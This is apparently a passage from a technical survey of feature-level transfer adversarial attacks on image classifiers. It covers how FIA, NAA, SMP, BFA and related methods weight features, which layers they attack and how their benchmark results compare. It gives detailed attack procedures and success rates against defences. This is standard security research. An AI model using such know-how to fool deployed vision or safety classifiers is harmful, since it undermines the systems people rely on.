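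The inversion is the difficult part because most combinations of feature values do not correspond to any image, let alone one within 16 grey levels of the original, so the search can only find an approximation. One natural way is to minimise the squared distance between the image's features A′ and the perturbed features A*. The derivative of this distance at a feature is 2 × (A′_f − A*_f). At the clean image, this is proportional to the total shift the attacker wants, so the first pixel step would be the same as in a weighted attack whose weights are the sum of all the updates. FMAA builds a similar sum from gradients along its path through pixel space.

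Later steps would differ from FMAA's because the distance loss stops pushing a feature once it reaches its intended value, so the rest of the budget can go to features that are still far from theirs. A weighted loss keeps rewarding changes in a feature however far it has already moved.

Liu and colleagues report that P2FA transfers better than the best previous attacks. In the 2026 benchmark, it comes second among the feature-level attacks, about 2 points behind BFA. These results support P2FA as a method, but the one-step argument needs a more specific test, such as comparing P2FA with one feature perturbation and with several while keeping the inversion the same.

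### Fine-tuning toward a chosen class

In a targeted attack, the attacker must strengthen features of a class that the picture doesn't show. If the picture shows a goose and the target class is "hippopotamus", gradients at the clean image are probably a poor guide to which features would make a convincing hippopotamus. Gradients at an altered image that the source model already classifies as a hippopotamus are more useful.

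The intermediate-level attack (ILA) of Huang and colleagues was an early method of this kind. It fine-tunes a finished adversarial image to push the features at a middle layer further in the direction they have already moved. Its loss is also linear, but it uses the difference between the altered and original features instead of importance weights.

Feature-space fine-tuning (FFT), which *Two Heads Are Better Than One* describes and extends, uses gradients instead:

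1. Run an ordinary targeted attack for 160 steps.
2. Compute the aggregate gradient of the chosen class's logit at the resulting adversarial image. Call it w_chosen.
3. Compute the aggregate gradient of the original class's logit at the clean image. Call it w_original.
4. Combine them: w = w_chosen − 0.2 × w_original.
5. Take ten more steps that raise Σ w_f × A′_f, without leaving the perturbation budget around the clean image.

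The weights for each class are measured on an image that the source model assigns to that class. The factor of 0.2 makes strengthening the chosen class matter more than suppressing the original one. A feature with weights of 0.3 for "hippopotamus" and 0.5 for "goose" gets 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the attack raises it even though it supports "goose" more strongly.

The weights don't change during the ten steps, so FFT in effect updates them once, late in the attack. This limits the computation, and the weights have little time to become outdated over so few steps.

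### Smoothing the weights and averaging the images

In December 2024, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* proposed averaging along fine-tuning (AaF), which makes three changes to FFT. It masks patches instead of single pixels, smooths the weights, and averages the images that the fine-tuning produces.

Gaussian smoothing replaces each weight with an average of the weights around it, in which nearer positions count more. Take four neighbouring weights in one feature map, 0, 0.9, −0.3 and 0.6, and a simple version that gives half the influence to the position itself and a quarter to each neighbour. The third weight becomes

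0.25 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.225

Smoothing has changed the sign of the −0.3 weight, so the attack now raises a feature it would have lowered. This helps only if the −0.3 was noise rather than a correct value. If the important regions form clusters, as the method assumes, an isolated weight of the opposite sign is suspect. *Two Heads* doesn't test smoothing separately from the other changes.

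The averaging applies to the images and not to the weights. During fine-tuning, the adversarial image tends to circle around the edge of a flat region of the loss. AaF takes five warm-up steps and then averages the images from ten more:

x_average ∝ 0.8⁹ × x₀ + 0.8⁸ × x₁ + … + 0.8 × x₈ + x₉

The published formula doesn't divide by the sum of the coefficients, which is about 4.5. With that division, the last image contributes 22 percent of the average and the first contributes 3 percent. The average lies within the perturbation budget because every image in the sum does.

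The idea comes from training, where averaging a network's parameters over the last part of training often makes it generalise better. To check that this also applies to attacks, the researchers plotted the chosen class's logit on three other networks for the first 20 images of the dataset. In most cases, AaF's image lay nearer than FFT's to the centre of the region where the logit was high.

They then tested the methods with a random wrong class for each image. The table starts from an attack that directly raises the chosen class's logit and shows how often three other networks predicted that class, on average, in percent:

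| Source | No fine-tuning | ILA | FFT | AaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47.0 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 55.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 29.2 | 39.0 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| VGG-16 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 11.3 |

The attack without fine-tuning ran for 200 steps, so the advantage of the other three doesn't come from extra steps. VGG-16 is a poor source here, although it is the best one in most non-targeted tests.

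FFT beats ILA by only 1 to 2 points, so most of the benefit comes from fine-tuning at a middle layer, and the gradient-based weights add little to ILA's simple difference between features. With ResNet-50 as the source and the least likely class as each image's target, ILA did slightly better than FFT (36.4 versus 35.0 percent), and AaF reached 38.8 percent.

AaF's lead over FFT could come from any of its three changes. The researchers tested the averaging separately by varying its decay factor, from using only the last image to weighting all images equally, and values between 0.4 and 0.8 generally worked best. This suggests that the averaging helps, whatever the smoothing and the patches add.

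Fine-tuning can also make an attack less successful. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the source, the logit attack without fine-tuning made DenseNet-121 predict the chosen class 78.6 percent of the time, and FFT reduced this to 76.0 percent. FFT also lowered the success rate for three of the four other starting attacks on DenseNet-121. These images already transferred well, and pushing them further in one fixed direction seems to have moved some of them away from what the two networks had in common. AaF recovered most or all of the loss, and the logit attack reached 79.3 percent.

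## Which layer should be weighted?

In a feature-level attack, the attacker must choose a layer before computing weights. The usual advice is to pick a middle layer, because late layers are specific to one network. Wang and colleagues advise against early layers because these have not learned the concepts that define a class. Zhang and colleagues add that low-level features, such as edges and textures, have less influence on the output.

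The weighted loss gives a second reason to avoid both ends of the network, whatever the layers contain. In the first convolutional layer, before its ReLU, every feature is a fixed weighted sum of pixel values. If the feature weights in the loss are also fixed, the loss is a weighted sum of pixel values too, and its gradient is the same at every step. Ten steps of 1.6 therefore move each pixel value by 16 in one direction, which makes the attack FGSM with an averaged gradient. Liu and colleagues make this one-step criticism of all fixed-weight attacks, and it is exactly true for this layer.

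At the other end, Inception and ResNet models finish with global average pooling and one layer of weights. The derivative of the logit with respect to a feature in the last convolutional layer is therefore the same for every image, and averaging it over masked copies changes nothing. Minimising the weighted loss then means minimising the logit, as in an ordinary iterative attack, which overfits. A layer in between avoids both extremes, but we can't tell from this reasoning which one is best.

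### Three tests on Inception-v3

The FIA, NAA and SAFER papers all compare different layers, using Inception-v3 as a source model. This network starts with five ordinary convolutional layers, from Conv1a to Conv4a. Eleven "mixed" blocks follow, from Mixed_5b to Mixed_7c, and each runs several convolutions in parallel and joins their outputs.

| Attack | Source models | Best transfer | Worse transfer |
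|---|---|---|---|
| FIA | Inception-v3, VGG-16 | middle layers | early and late layers |
| NAA | Inception-v3 | Conv4a, Mixed_5b | Conv1a, Conv2b, Mixed_6a, Mixed_7a |
| SAFER | Inception-v3 | from Conv4a to Mixed_6a | before Conv4a, after Mixed_6a |

(Zhang and colleagues write "Mix4a", but Inception-v3 has no mixed block with that number, so they presumably mean Conv4a.)

All three attacks use Mixed_5b. In NAA's test, the deep layers gave the highest success rate on the source model, which would be expected if attacks on those layers overfit to that model. Luo and colleagues found that the best depth depends on the target model. SAFER's success against adversarially trained models peaked at Conv4a and declined slightly at deeper layers, while its success against normally trained models dropped clearly only after Mixed_6a. They chose Mixed_5b as a compromise.

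The agreement among the three tests is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The attacks share a loss and differ mainly in how they alter the copies of the image, so the tests largely repeat one measurement on one network. Only FIA's test on VGG-16 uses a different source network.

"Middle" is also a loose description, because outside VGG-16 the attacked layers are closer to the start of the network than to its centre. In VGG-16, FIA attacks Conv3_3, the seventh of 13 convolutional layers. In Inception-v3, however, the attacked layer is Mixed_5b, the first of eleven mixed blocks, and in ResNet-152 it comes after 11 of the 50 residual units. In Inception-ResNet-v2, FIA and NAA attack Conv4a, which precedes all the mixed blocks.

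### Choosing a layer by its results

Wang and colleagues first picked a few middle layers for each source model and then chose one "according to the empirical results". They don't say which target models or images they used to choose it. If they used the same ones in the final comparison, the choice of layer favours FIA.

Part of the advantage would be luck. Suppose five layers all have a true success rate of 80 percent. With 1,000 images, each measured rate has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the highest of five independent measurements would average about 81.5 percent. The layers share the same images, so the real effect is probably smaller. A larger problem is that a transfer attacker has no access to the target, so they could not choose a layer this way.

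The choice of layer can also put competing attacks at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues ran NRDM and FDA on the layer they chose for FIA, although a different layer might suit those attacks' losses better. NAA and SAFER mostly use FIA's layers, so a favourable choice of layer is unlikely to explain their lead over FIA.

### The Intermediate Level Attack

Huang and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can choose a layer using the source model alone. Their Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) starts again from the clean image and, with the finished adversarial image as a guide, pushes one layer's features as far as possible in the guide's direction:

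maximise D · G

G is the guide's features minus the clean image's features, and D is the new image's features minus the clean image's features. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A second version of the loss balances the length of D against its direction. It transferred about 1 point better, but the balance needed tuning for each model.

To choose a layer, they run ILA once on every candidate layer. For each resulting image, they measure the disturbance at all the layers:

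disturbance = ‖D‖₂ / ‖G‖₂

If the guide moves a layer's features by a distance of 10 and ILA moves them by 20, the disturbance is 20/10 = 2. Across the network's layers, the disturbance often peaks at the one ILA attacked. The rule is to choose the latest layer that still produces a peak.

They tested the rule on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, with four source networks, three targets for each and two kinds of guide. In 19 of the 24 cases, the rule picked the layer that a search on the target models found to be best. In the other five, all with GoogLeNet as the source, the target's accuracy was between 0.4 and 7.3 points higher than with the best layer. With MI-FGSM guides on GoogLeNet, the rule chose layer 9 when layer 3 was best, but the difference was at most 1.3 points.

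These figures probably overstate how well the rule works, because Huang and colleagues derived it from the behaviour of the same four networks. FIA, NAA and SAFER do not use the rule.

On ImageNet, ILA attacked Conv4a of Inception-v3 with a perturbation limit of about 15 grey levels. Inception-v4 classified 36.3 percent of TAP's images correctly, but only 15.2 percent after ILA used them as guides. With DIM's images as guides, accuracy fell from 50.2 to 26.7 percent. ILA worked well at Conv4a, one step before Mixed_5b, even though it has no importance weights.

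Huang and colleagues attribute the best depth to three effects. The first is that the guide's features align more closely with the "best transfer direction" in later layers. They estimated this direction from perturbations that fool several networks at once. When they used such a perturbation as the guide, ILA improved most in the early layers, where the ordinary guide had been poor.

The other two effects concern how linear the rest of the network is. ILA's loss is linear in the features, so it approximates the output better when fewer ReLUs follow the attacked layer. Near the output, however, the source model becomes more linear than the decision boundary that many networks share, and the approximation fits only the source. This was tested by adding three linear layers to the end of a ResNet-18, with or without ReLUs between them. ILA lost less of its effect in the late layers with the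 ReLUs. The weighted loss is also linear in the features, so the same trade-off should apply to FIA.

### Combining layers

An attacker can also use several layers instead of one. The earlier attacks TAP and FDA summed their losses over many layers. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) perturbed several layers at once to make their features resemble those of a chosen class.

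When an attack adds up weighted losses from several layers, its direction can depend on the scale of each loss. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss at a shallow layer by 0.03 and lowers the loss at a middle layer by 0.01. The sum rises by 0.02, so the attack darkens the pixel. If the attacker divides the shallow loss by 4, the sum falls by 0.0025 and the attack brightens the pixel instead. Scaling each layer's weights to unit length doesn't remove this dependence, because the activations and their response to the pixels also differ in size between layers.

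*A Multi-Layer Feature Importance Attack Method Based on Iterative Accumulated Gradients* (Wu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that combines attacks on several middle layers, with weights computed from gradients accumulated over iterations. Compared with the best rival attack tested, it did about equally well against normally trained models, with less computation, and 2.6 points better against defences. Either the accumulated gradients or the extra layers could account for that gain.

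The multi-feature attention attack (MFAA) uses both middle and deep layers. It apparently forms its weights by passing gradients from the deeper layers to the shallower ones, so that later layers affect how heavily earlier features are weighted. In the supplement to *SMP-Attack*, MFAA beat FIA by 1.5 to 8 points on convolutional targets, depending on the source model.

### SMP-Attack's patches

*SMP-Attack* (SMP) changes both the masks and the layers. It keeps FIA's aggregate gradient but masks irregular patches instead of single pixels or the squares used in the Random Patch Attack.

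SMP makes the patches with SLIC, a standard method for dividing a picture into small regions of similar colour. SLIC assigns each pixel to the patch centre nearest to it in position and colour, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats this about four to ten times. The setting d controls the size of the patches, and c controls how much position counts relative to colour.

For example, a white pixel might lie 2 pixels from the centre of a grass patch and 3 pixels from the centre of a plumage patch. At a high c it joins the grass because that centre is closer, while at a low c it joins the plumage because the colours match, so the edge of the patch follows the edge of the goose. SMP varies both settings between copies, which gives the masks different sizes and shapes. With VGG-16 and Inception-ResNet-v2 as sources, varying both worked better than varying either alone.

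*SMP-Attack* proves that FIA and Random Patch are special cases of SMP. If c is infinite, only position counts and the patches become regular. If d is also 0, each patch is a single pixel. The proof shows that SMP's best possible setting is at least as good as the two older attacks, but not that the published setting is. The supplement still uses the proof to explain SMP's better results.

### One shallow step, then nine in the middle

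SMP also avoids the problem of scale by attacking its two layers in turn. The first of its ten steps uses weights from a shallow layer, and the other nine use weights from the usual middle layer:

| Source | Attacked in the first step | Attacked in the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Conv1a | Mixed_5b |
| VGG-16 | Conv1_1 | Conv3_3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Conv1a | Conv4a |
| VGG-19 | Conv1_1 | Conv3_4 |
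| ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 | end of block 1 | end of block 2 |

The masks have small, fairly regular patches in the shallow-layer stage and larger patches that follow colour more closely in the middle-layer stage.

*SMP-Attack* attributes the benefit of the first stage to generic features in shallow layers. But at the first convolutional layer, at least in the VGG and Inception models, a weighted step is almost the same as a step along the pixel gradient averaged over masked copies of the image, much like SmoothGrad. A simpler explanation may therefore be that the first stage gives the attack a better starting direction, whatever the shallow features represent.

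Attacking the layers in stages worked better than adding their losses or alternating between them. A schedule of one shallow step and nine middle steps beat the five others tested. Two shallow steps were worse than one, and replacing middle steps with deep ones lowered success, which *SMP-Attack* attributes to overfitting. This is some evidence against MFAA's use of deep layers, although MFAA combines them differently.

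The supplement recommends spending 10 to 50 percent of the steps on the shallow layer, but its experiments hardly support a range that wide. In ten-step runs, spending 20 percent on the shallow layer was already worse than spending 10 percent. In longer runs, five shallow steps worked better than 15 or 25, but no values in between were tested. The schedule test also used many of the same target models as the main comparison, which raises the same concern as FIA's choice of layer.

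### SMP-Attack's results

The supplement compares the attacks from three source models. The table gives average success rates in percent on convolutional networks other than the source, about half of them adversarially trained, and on eleven transformers, three of them adversarially trained:

| Source and targets | FIA | Random Patch | MFAA | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, convolutional | 78.1 | 83.9 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
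| VGG-19, convolutional | 92.3 | 93.0 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| Inception-v3, convolutional | 58.7 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| ResNet-50, transformers | 41.2 | 48.8 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| VGG-19, transformers | 57.4 | 61.3 | 63.2 | 67.9 |
| Inception-v3, transformers | 31.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 | 40.2 |

SMP has the highest average in every row, but its lead over the next best attack ranges from almost 5 points to a fraction of a point. With Inception-v3 as the source, BFA reaches 68.1 percent on convolutional targets, about the same as SMP. DANAA beats SMP against the three models with ensemble adversarial training (55.4, 33.5 and 55.1 percent versus 50.4, 28.4 and 49.4). SMP's gains on transformers also come almost entirely from the normally trained ones. From ResNet-50, it fools the three adversarially trained transformers slightly less often than Random Patch does.

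SMP has the highest average in all but two of the supplement's settings, contrary to the supplement's claim that it leads in all of them. Both exceptions occur when every attack is combined with PIDIM. MFAA leads by 96.6 to 95.8 percent with VGG-19 as the source model, and NEAA, another feature-level attack, leads by about 0.3 points with Inception-v3. The ranking of the older attacks also varies between tests. With ResNet-50 as the source model, BFA averages 66.3 percent here, well below FIA, but it was far ahead of FIA in the 2026 benchmark.

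The two-stage schedule also works without SMP's patches. FIA, Random Patch, NAA and NEAA all improved when they used the shallow layer for their first step, so part of SMP's lead over their ordinary versions comes from the schedule. Comparing the attacks with the same two stages would be a fairer test of the patches.

Computing the second set of weights also raised the average time per image from 5.15 to 11.25 seconds for SMP and from 2.74 to 4.97 seconds for FIA, although *SMP-Attack* describes the overhead as insignificant. With ResNet-152 as the source and VGG-16 as the target, SMP needed an average of 4.74 steps to cause a first error, compared with 4.79 for MFAA and 5.57 for FIA.

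## How much does refinement help when attacks are tested alike?

Most of the success rates for refined weights come from the researchers who proposed the refinement, and they chose the source models, layers and rival attacks. The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues runs the attacks under shared conditions. It generates every adversarial image on ResNet-50, with the usual perturbation budget and number of steps. It then tests the images on three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. The defences are an adversarially trained model, randomised smoothing, and three methods that first clean the image with a trained denoiser (HGD), a purifying network (NRP) or a diffusion model (DiffPure).

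### The averages, recalculated

The benchmark prints one average per attack, and some of these don't match the results in the same row. The printed averages also include the source model, which says nothing about transfer. This table gives the printed average, the average recalculated from all 13 results, and the average over the 12 targets alone, in percent:

| Attack | Printed | Recalculated | Without the source |
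|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| FIA | 38.6 | 41.0 | 36.2 |
| NAA | 40.5 | 40.6 | 36.9 |
| FMAA | 48.6 | 49.8 | 45.8 |
| DANAA | 56.6 | 55.1 | 51.6 |
| Random Patch | 59.5 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| P2FA | 69.3 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| BFA | 71.6 | 71.1 | 68.9 |

The largest error is in FIA's lead over MI-FGSM, which is printed as 0.3 points but is actually 2.7, or 3.1 without the source model. The corrected lead is still small. The order of the other attacks stays the same, although FIA moves slightly ahead of NAA when the source model is included.

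The refinements add far more than FIA itself does. Random Patch, which replaces FIA's single-pixel masks with patches, gains 21 points over FIA, and BFA, which computes its weights from half-finished adversarial images, gains almost 33. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that refined weighting consistently outperforms FIA, but NAA does worse than FIA on all three convolutional targets.

The gains also depend on the kind of target. The next table splits the 12 targets into groups and adds three attacks that weight no features:

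| Attack | Convolutional | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| FIA | 59.1 | 24.7 | 31.8 |
| NAA | 52.8 | 31.2 | 31.9 |
| FMAA | 71.1 | 38.6 | 36.4 |
| DANAA | 79.6 | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| Random Patch | 82.7 | 52.2 | 46.2 |
| P2FA | 93.2 | 69.5 | 48.8 |
| BFA | 90.4 | 73.5 | 52.3 |
| DIM | 64.8 | 40.5 | 38.1 |
| GRA | 83.3 | 63.0 | 56.6 |
| DRA | 96.5 | 82.0 | 82.3 |

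FIA improves on MI-FGSM by 9.5 points on convolutional networks, but hardly at all on transformers and defences, which make up nine of the 12 targets. BFA leads P2FA overall because it does better on those two groups. P2FA does better on convolutional networks, so it could have ranked first on a benchmark that included more of them.

### Why is FIA's gain so small here?

FIA's gain in earlier tests was much larger. In 2021, it doubled MI-FGSM's success rate for attacks made on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4. In the 2025 tests of SAFER by Luo and colleagues, FIA beat MI-FGSM on the seven other convolutional networks by an average of 32 points with Inception-v3 as the source, 27 with ResNet-152, 20 with Inception-v4 and 17 with VGG-16. Three of the four researchers behind SAFER also worked on the benchmark, so rivalry between research groups probably doesn't explain the difference.

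ResNet-152 is the source in those tests that most resembles the benchmark's ResNet-50. Inception-v3 is a target in both, and these are the success rates against it:

| Attack | 2025, from ResNet-152 | 2026, from ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 52.6 | 37.4 |
| FIA | 80.6 | 40.2 |
| NAA | 83.9 | 38.2 |
| Random Patch | 81.4 | 76.3 |

Random Patch loses 5 points between the two tests, while FIA loses 40 and NAA loses 46. A factor that affects all the attacks equally would not easily explain these differences.

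The test setups differ in several such ways. The original code by Wang, Guo and colleagues runs FIA in TensorFlow on networks trained for that framework, while the benchmark's library uses PyTorch, so two networks with the same name can have different weights. For the ResNet family, Wang, Ge and colleagues also recommend the updated weights in torchvision, PyTorch's image library. These weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. The benchmark shrinks the images from 299 to 224 pixels, whereas Luo and colleagues use the full size. But Random Patch is tested with the same source model, framework and image size in the benchmark, and it still transfers well.

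Using ResNet-50 as the source model does not explain the result by itself either. In the supplement to *SMP-Attack*, FIA with ResNet-50 as the source trailed Random Patch by 6 points on convolutional networks, whereas it trails by 24 points in the benchmark.

One remaining possible cause is the settings specific to FIA and NAA, such as the attacked layer, the drop rate and the number of copies. Wang, Guo and colleagues never used ResNet-50 as a source, so they published no layer for it, and anyone who runs FIA on it has to choose one. The benchmark gives such settings only in its code, and its article includes no test of different layers. Another possibility is that single-pixel masks work badly with this version of ResNet-50, while patches work well.

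In the benchmark, NAA fools even its own source model only 84.7 percent of the time. When Luo and colleagues used one source model at a time, NAA fooled each of the four at least 96 percent of the time. FIA fools its source model 98.0 percent of the time in the benchmark, so its problem is limited to transfer.

In the *TransferAttack* library, FIA does poorly with both ResNets as the source, while NAA does poorly only with ResNet-50. The library, to which Xiaosen Wang, Zeyuan Yin and others contributed, once listed results with ResNet-18 as the source and a different set of 1,000 images. In those results, FIA did worse than MI-FGSM on the source and on all 11 targets, averaging 28.2 percent on the targets compared with 35.8 percent for MI-FGSM. NAA averaged 45.0 percent on the targets and fooled the source 99.5 percent of the time.

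Luo and colleagues also found that NAA lost its usual advantage over FIA and Random Patch when they combined it with three attacks that change how gradients pass backward through ResNet-50. They found this surprising and did not explain it. This result and the benchmark together suggest that NAA may be poorly suited to ResNet-50.

The cause of FIA's weak result is unknown. A direct test would run FIA and Random Patch on the same ResNet-50, with the same layer and number of copies, and change only the masks. If FIA then did well, the settings would explain its weak result. If it still did poorly, single-pixel masks would be much less reliable than the papers from 2021 to 2025 suggest. Until someone runs that test, the benchmark is good evidence that FIA's gain can disappear, but it doesn't reliably show how large the gain typically is.

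FMAA's ranking also depends on the source model. It beats MI-FGSM by almost 13 points on the target models when the source is ResNet-50, but trails it by more than 2 points when the source is ResNet-18. FMAA updates its weights at every step, so a poor choice of layer or mask could affect it as it does FIA. Random Patch beats MI-FGSM from both source models, by 24 and 14 points.

### Attacks that weight no features

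The benchmark includes attacks that target the same middle layers without importance weights. TAP, a 2018 attack that increases the distance between feature maps, fools VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 more than 93 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 and 65.8 percent for FIA. ILA, which uses a finished adversarial image as its guide, fools the 12 targets 34.5 percent of the time on average, less than 2 points below FIA. With ResNet-18 as the source, ILA beat FIA by 8 points. In these tests, FIA's weights are no better than using no weights, but the refined weights of Random Patch, P2FA and BFA are better than using none.

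The gradient relevance attack (GRA) uses the output loss instead of a middle layer. At each step, it averages the pixel gradients at several points near the current image, which resembles applying SmoothGrad to that loss throughout the attack. It also takes smaller steps for pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign between steps. GRA averages 65.4 percent on the 12 targets, more than every feature-level attack in the first table except P2FA and BFA.

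GRA also beats all of those feature-level attacks against the defences. It fools the classifier behind DiffPure 41.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.0 percent for BFA, and fools randomised smoothing 43.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent for BFA. Part of the benefit that researchers attribute to refined feature weights may therefore come from averaging gradients over varied images, which an attacker can also do when attacking the model's output.

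The distribution relevant attack (DRA) changes the source model instead of the loss. It first fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that its gradients match the distribution of real photographs in each class. Lowering the goose score should then move an image away from what real photographs of geese have in common, not just across a boundary specific to one network. DRA averages 85.8 percent on the 12 targets, 17 points more than BFA. It fools the adversarially trained model 70.8 percent of the time, while none of the feature-level attacks in the first table exceeds 45 percent.

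DRA's result shows that improving the source model can raise transferability much more than refining the weights on an unchanged one. But Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that comparisons between categories of attack can mislead, because an attacker can combine them. For example, an attacker could compute FIA's or BFA's weights on DRA's fine-tuned model. The benchmark does not test such combinations, so the weights might add several points there or none.

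OPS averages 91.2 percent in the benchmark with the source included, compared with 86.4 percent for DRA. It applies many image transformations and random perturbations while computing the gradient. It works on an ordinary ResNet-50 and does not weight features.

Feature weights help less when the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the network should predict. These targeted attacks run for 300 steps in the benchmark. BFA, the best feature-level attack in the non-targeted tests, produces the chosen class in 2.5 percent of cases on average across the 12 targets. FFT, which fine-tunes the image with weights for both the chosen and the original class, reaches 6.3 percent. The simpler Logit attack, which just raises the chosen class's logit, reaches 11.2 percent. CFM, which mixes features of unaltered pictures into the network while the attack runs, reaches 32.4 percent.

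FFT's result conflicts with *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, where FFT improved on a logit attack from ResNet-50, and with the older results in *TransferAttack*, where FFT from ResNet-18 beat the Logit attack on all three other convolutional networks. FFT depends on its starting image, so a different starting attack could explain the disagreement.

### What the gains cost

An attack that computes more gradients has more chances to average out the peculiarities of the source model. Wang, Ge and colleagues observe that many recent attacks owe their success to this extra work and recommend that researchers report it. Their own tables list only success rates, but the published settings allow a rough count for some attacks:

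| Attack | Gradients per image | Average on the 12 targets |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 33.1 |
| DIM | 10 | 45.6 |
| FIA | 40 | 36.2 |
| NAA | 40 | 36.9 |
| Random Patch | 70 | 57.3 |
| FMAA | 310 | 45.8 |

The counts come from the original papers, so the benchmark's versions may differ. For instance, Luo and colleagues gave Random Patch 30 copies instead of 60, which reduces its total from 70 to 40.

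DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the input, beats FIA and NAA with a quarter as many gradients and matches FMAA with about one thirtieth as many. On ResNet-18, DIM averaged 50.5 percent, slightly more than Random Patch. More gradients therefore don't guarantee better transfer, and an input change that takes little compute is a stronger baseline than plain MI-FGSM.

GRA probably needs many more gradients than DIM, because it samples several points at every step. The benchmark's article doesn't give the number of points. With four gradients per step, GRA would use as many in total as FIA, and with 31 it would use as many as FMAA. BFA and P2FA also compute extra gradients, so their lead over FIA doesn't show how efficient they are.

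Counting gradients also overstates how much computation feature-level attacks need. To compute a weight, FIA runs a copy of the image through the whole network but sends the gradient back only to the attacked layer. Each attack step can run forward only to that layer, then back to the pixels. Suppose a full forward pass and a full backward pass each take 1 unit of computation, and the attacked layer divides the work in half. Ten steps of MI-FGSM take 10 × 2 = 20 units. FIA takes 30 × 1.5 = 45 units for its weights and 10 × 1 = 10 for its steps. Its total of 55 is 2.75 times that of MI-FGSM, although it computes four times as many gradients. FMAA would take 300 × 1.5 + 10 = 460 units, or 23 times as much as MI-FGSM.

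DRA instead requires fine-tuning, which takes training data and computing time. The attacker does this once and can then alter any number of images. A per-image count leaves out the fine-tuning, which is a lot of computation for one image but may be little per image when spread over a million.

### What a fair comparison requires

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is another shared test, with 30 transfer attacks and 29 attacks that query the target. It divides every transfer attack into the same four stages: transforming the image, computing a gradient, turning the gradient into a direction and taking a step. A feature-level attack changes the loss in the second stage, so a researcher can replace only that stage and keep the momentum, step size and everything else the same. This prevents accidental differences in the code from influencing the result.

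A shared pipeline doesn't determine the settings that only some attacks have. FIA requires choosing a layer of the source model to attack, and a poor choice can ruin the attack. MI-FGSM has no such setting, so changing the source model doesn't hurt it in this way. Using each attack's original settings doesn't solve the problem if they were chosen for another network. A fairer procedure would try the same number of settings for every attack on one set of images and target models, then test each attack's best setting on new images and models.

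The perturbation budget can also favour one kind of attack. Zheng and colleagues found that FIA, NAA and DRA generally need larger budgets to maintain their strong performance. The usual budget of 16 grey levels may therefore make them look stronger relative to attacks that work well at smaller budgets. DRA's large lead in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues might narrow at 8 or 4 grey levels, but the benchmark uses only one budget.

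Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial images transfer more easily between models trained in the same way, so training matters as well as architecture. If researchers update the source model's weights but keep older target models, success rates may fall for reasons unrelated to the attack. They would need to name the exact weights they used, because "ResNet-50" specifies only the architecture.

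Success rates can also hide large differences between attacks when they count images that the target model already misclassified. Suppose the adversarially trained model misclassifies 39 percent of the original images and still misclassifies them after the attack. FIA's score of 41.1 percent would then mean it fooled the model on about 3 percent of the images the model originally classified correctly, compared with 9 percent for BFA, which scored 44.6 percent, and 18 percent for GRA, which scored 49.7 percent. The older version of *TransferAttack* reduced this problem by choosing, where possible, images that all its models classified correctly.

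Some tests give attacks an advantage by using images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file cannot store. Wang, Ge and colleagues point out this problem in several studies and recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG first. PNG only rounds the values, while JPG compression removes fine detail and is itself a defence. In tests by Luo and colleagues, JPG compression held MI-FGSM to 29.6 percent but FIA to only 68.0 percent, so the choice of format could change the gap between attacks.

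When Luo and colleagues used Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and ResNet-152 together as sources, FIA beat MI-FGSM by 22 points on the five other networks, and SAFER beat FIA by another 10. Luo and colleagues averaged the models' losses for both FIA and SAFER, so that comparison is like for like. But they combined the models' logits for MI-FGSM, so the 22-point gap reflects the way the models were combined as well as the attack itself.

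Luo and colleagues also combined the feature-level attacks with other techniques that improve transfer. With three attacks that transform the image, including DIM, SAFER beat the best older feature-level attack by 2.8 to 3.9 points on average. With three techniques that change how gradients pass through ResNet-50, its average lead was 0.7 to 2.4 points. Better weights still helped, but by much less than the 21 to 33 points that separate Random Patch and BFA from FIA in the benchmark.

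## Do the weights mark features that networks share, and can a defence use them?

Most researchers who build feature-level attacks attribute transferability to features that networks share. Networks trained on the same photographs learn to recognise a goose from much the same features, such as its beak, neck and plumage, because these work in most pictures. Each network also learns some features of its own. In this account, refined weights are high for the shared features and low for the network-specific ones, so an attack that follows the weights uses its perturbation budget on features that the target model also relies on.

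Zhang and colleagues, who designed NAA, treat it as established that the most critical features are "shared among different DNN models" (deep neural networks), citing the papers on FDA and NRDM. But those papers largely show that images made on one network also disturb others, which is what shared features are supposed to explain. Chen and colleagues, who designed Attack on Attention (AoA), show heatmaps from VGG-19, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 for three pictures, and the three networks highlight similar areas. In *Towards a 3D Transfer-Based Black-Box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the claim to point clouds, which describe an object by points on its surface. They observe that networks of different designs rely on the same critical features, and their attack, which damages those features first, beats earlier ones by a large margin on two datasets.

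If this explanation is right, importance scores for the same picture should agree across networks, and refined scores should agree more than raw ones. Attacks should also transfer best between networks whose scores agree most.

### Heatmaps that move off the object

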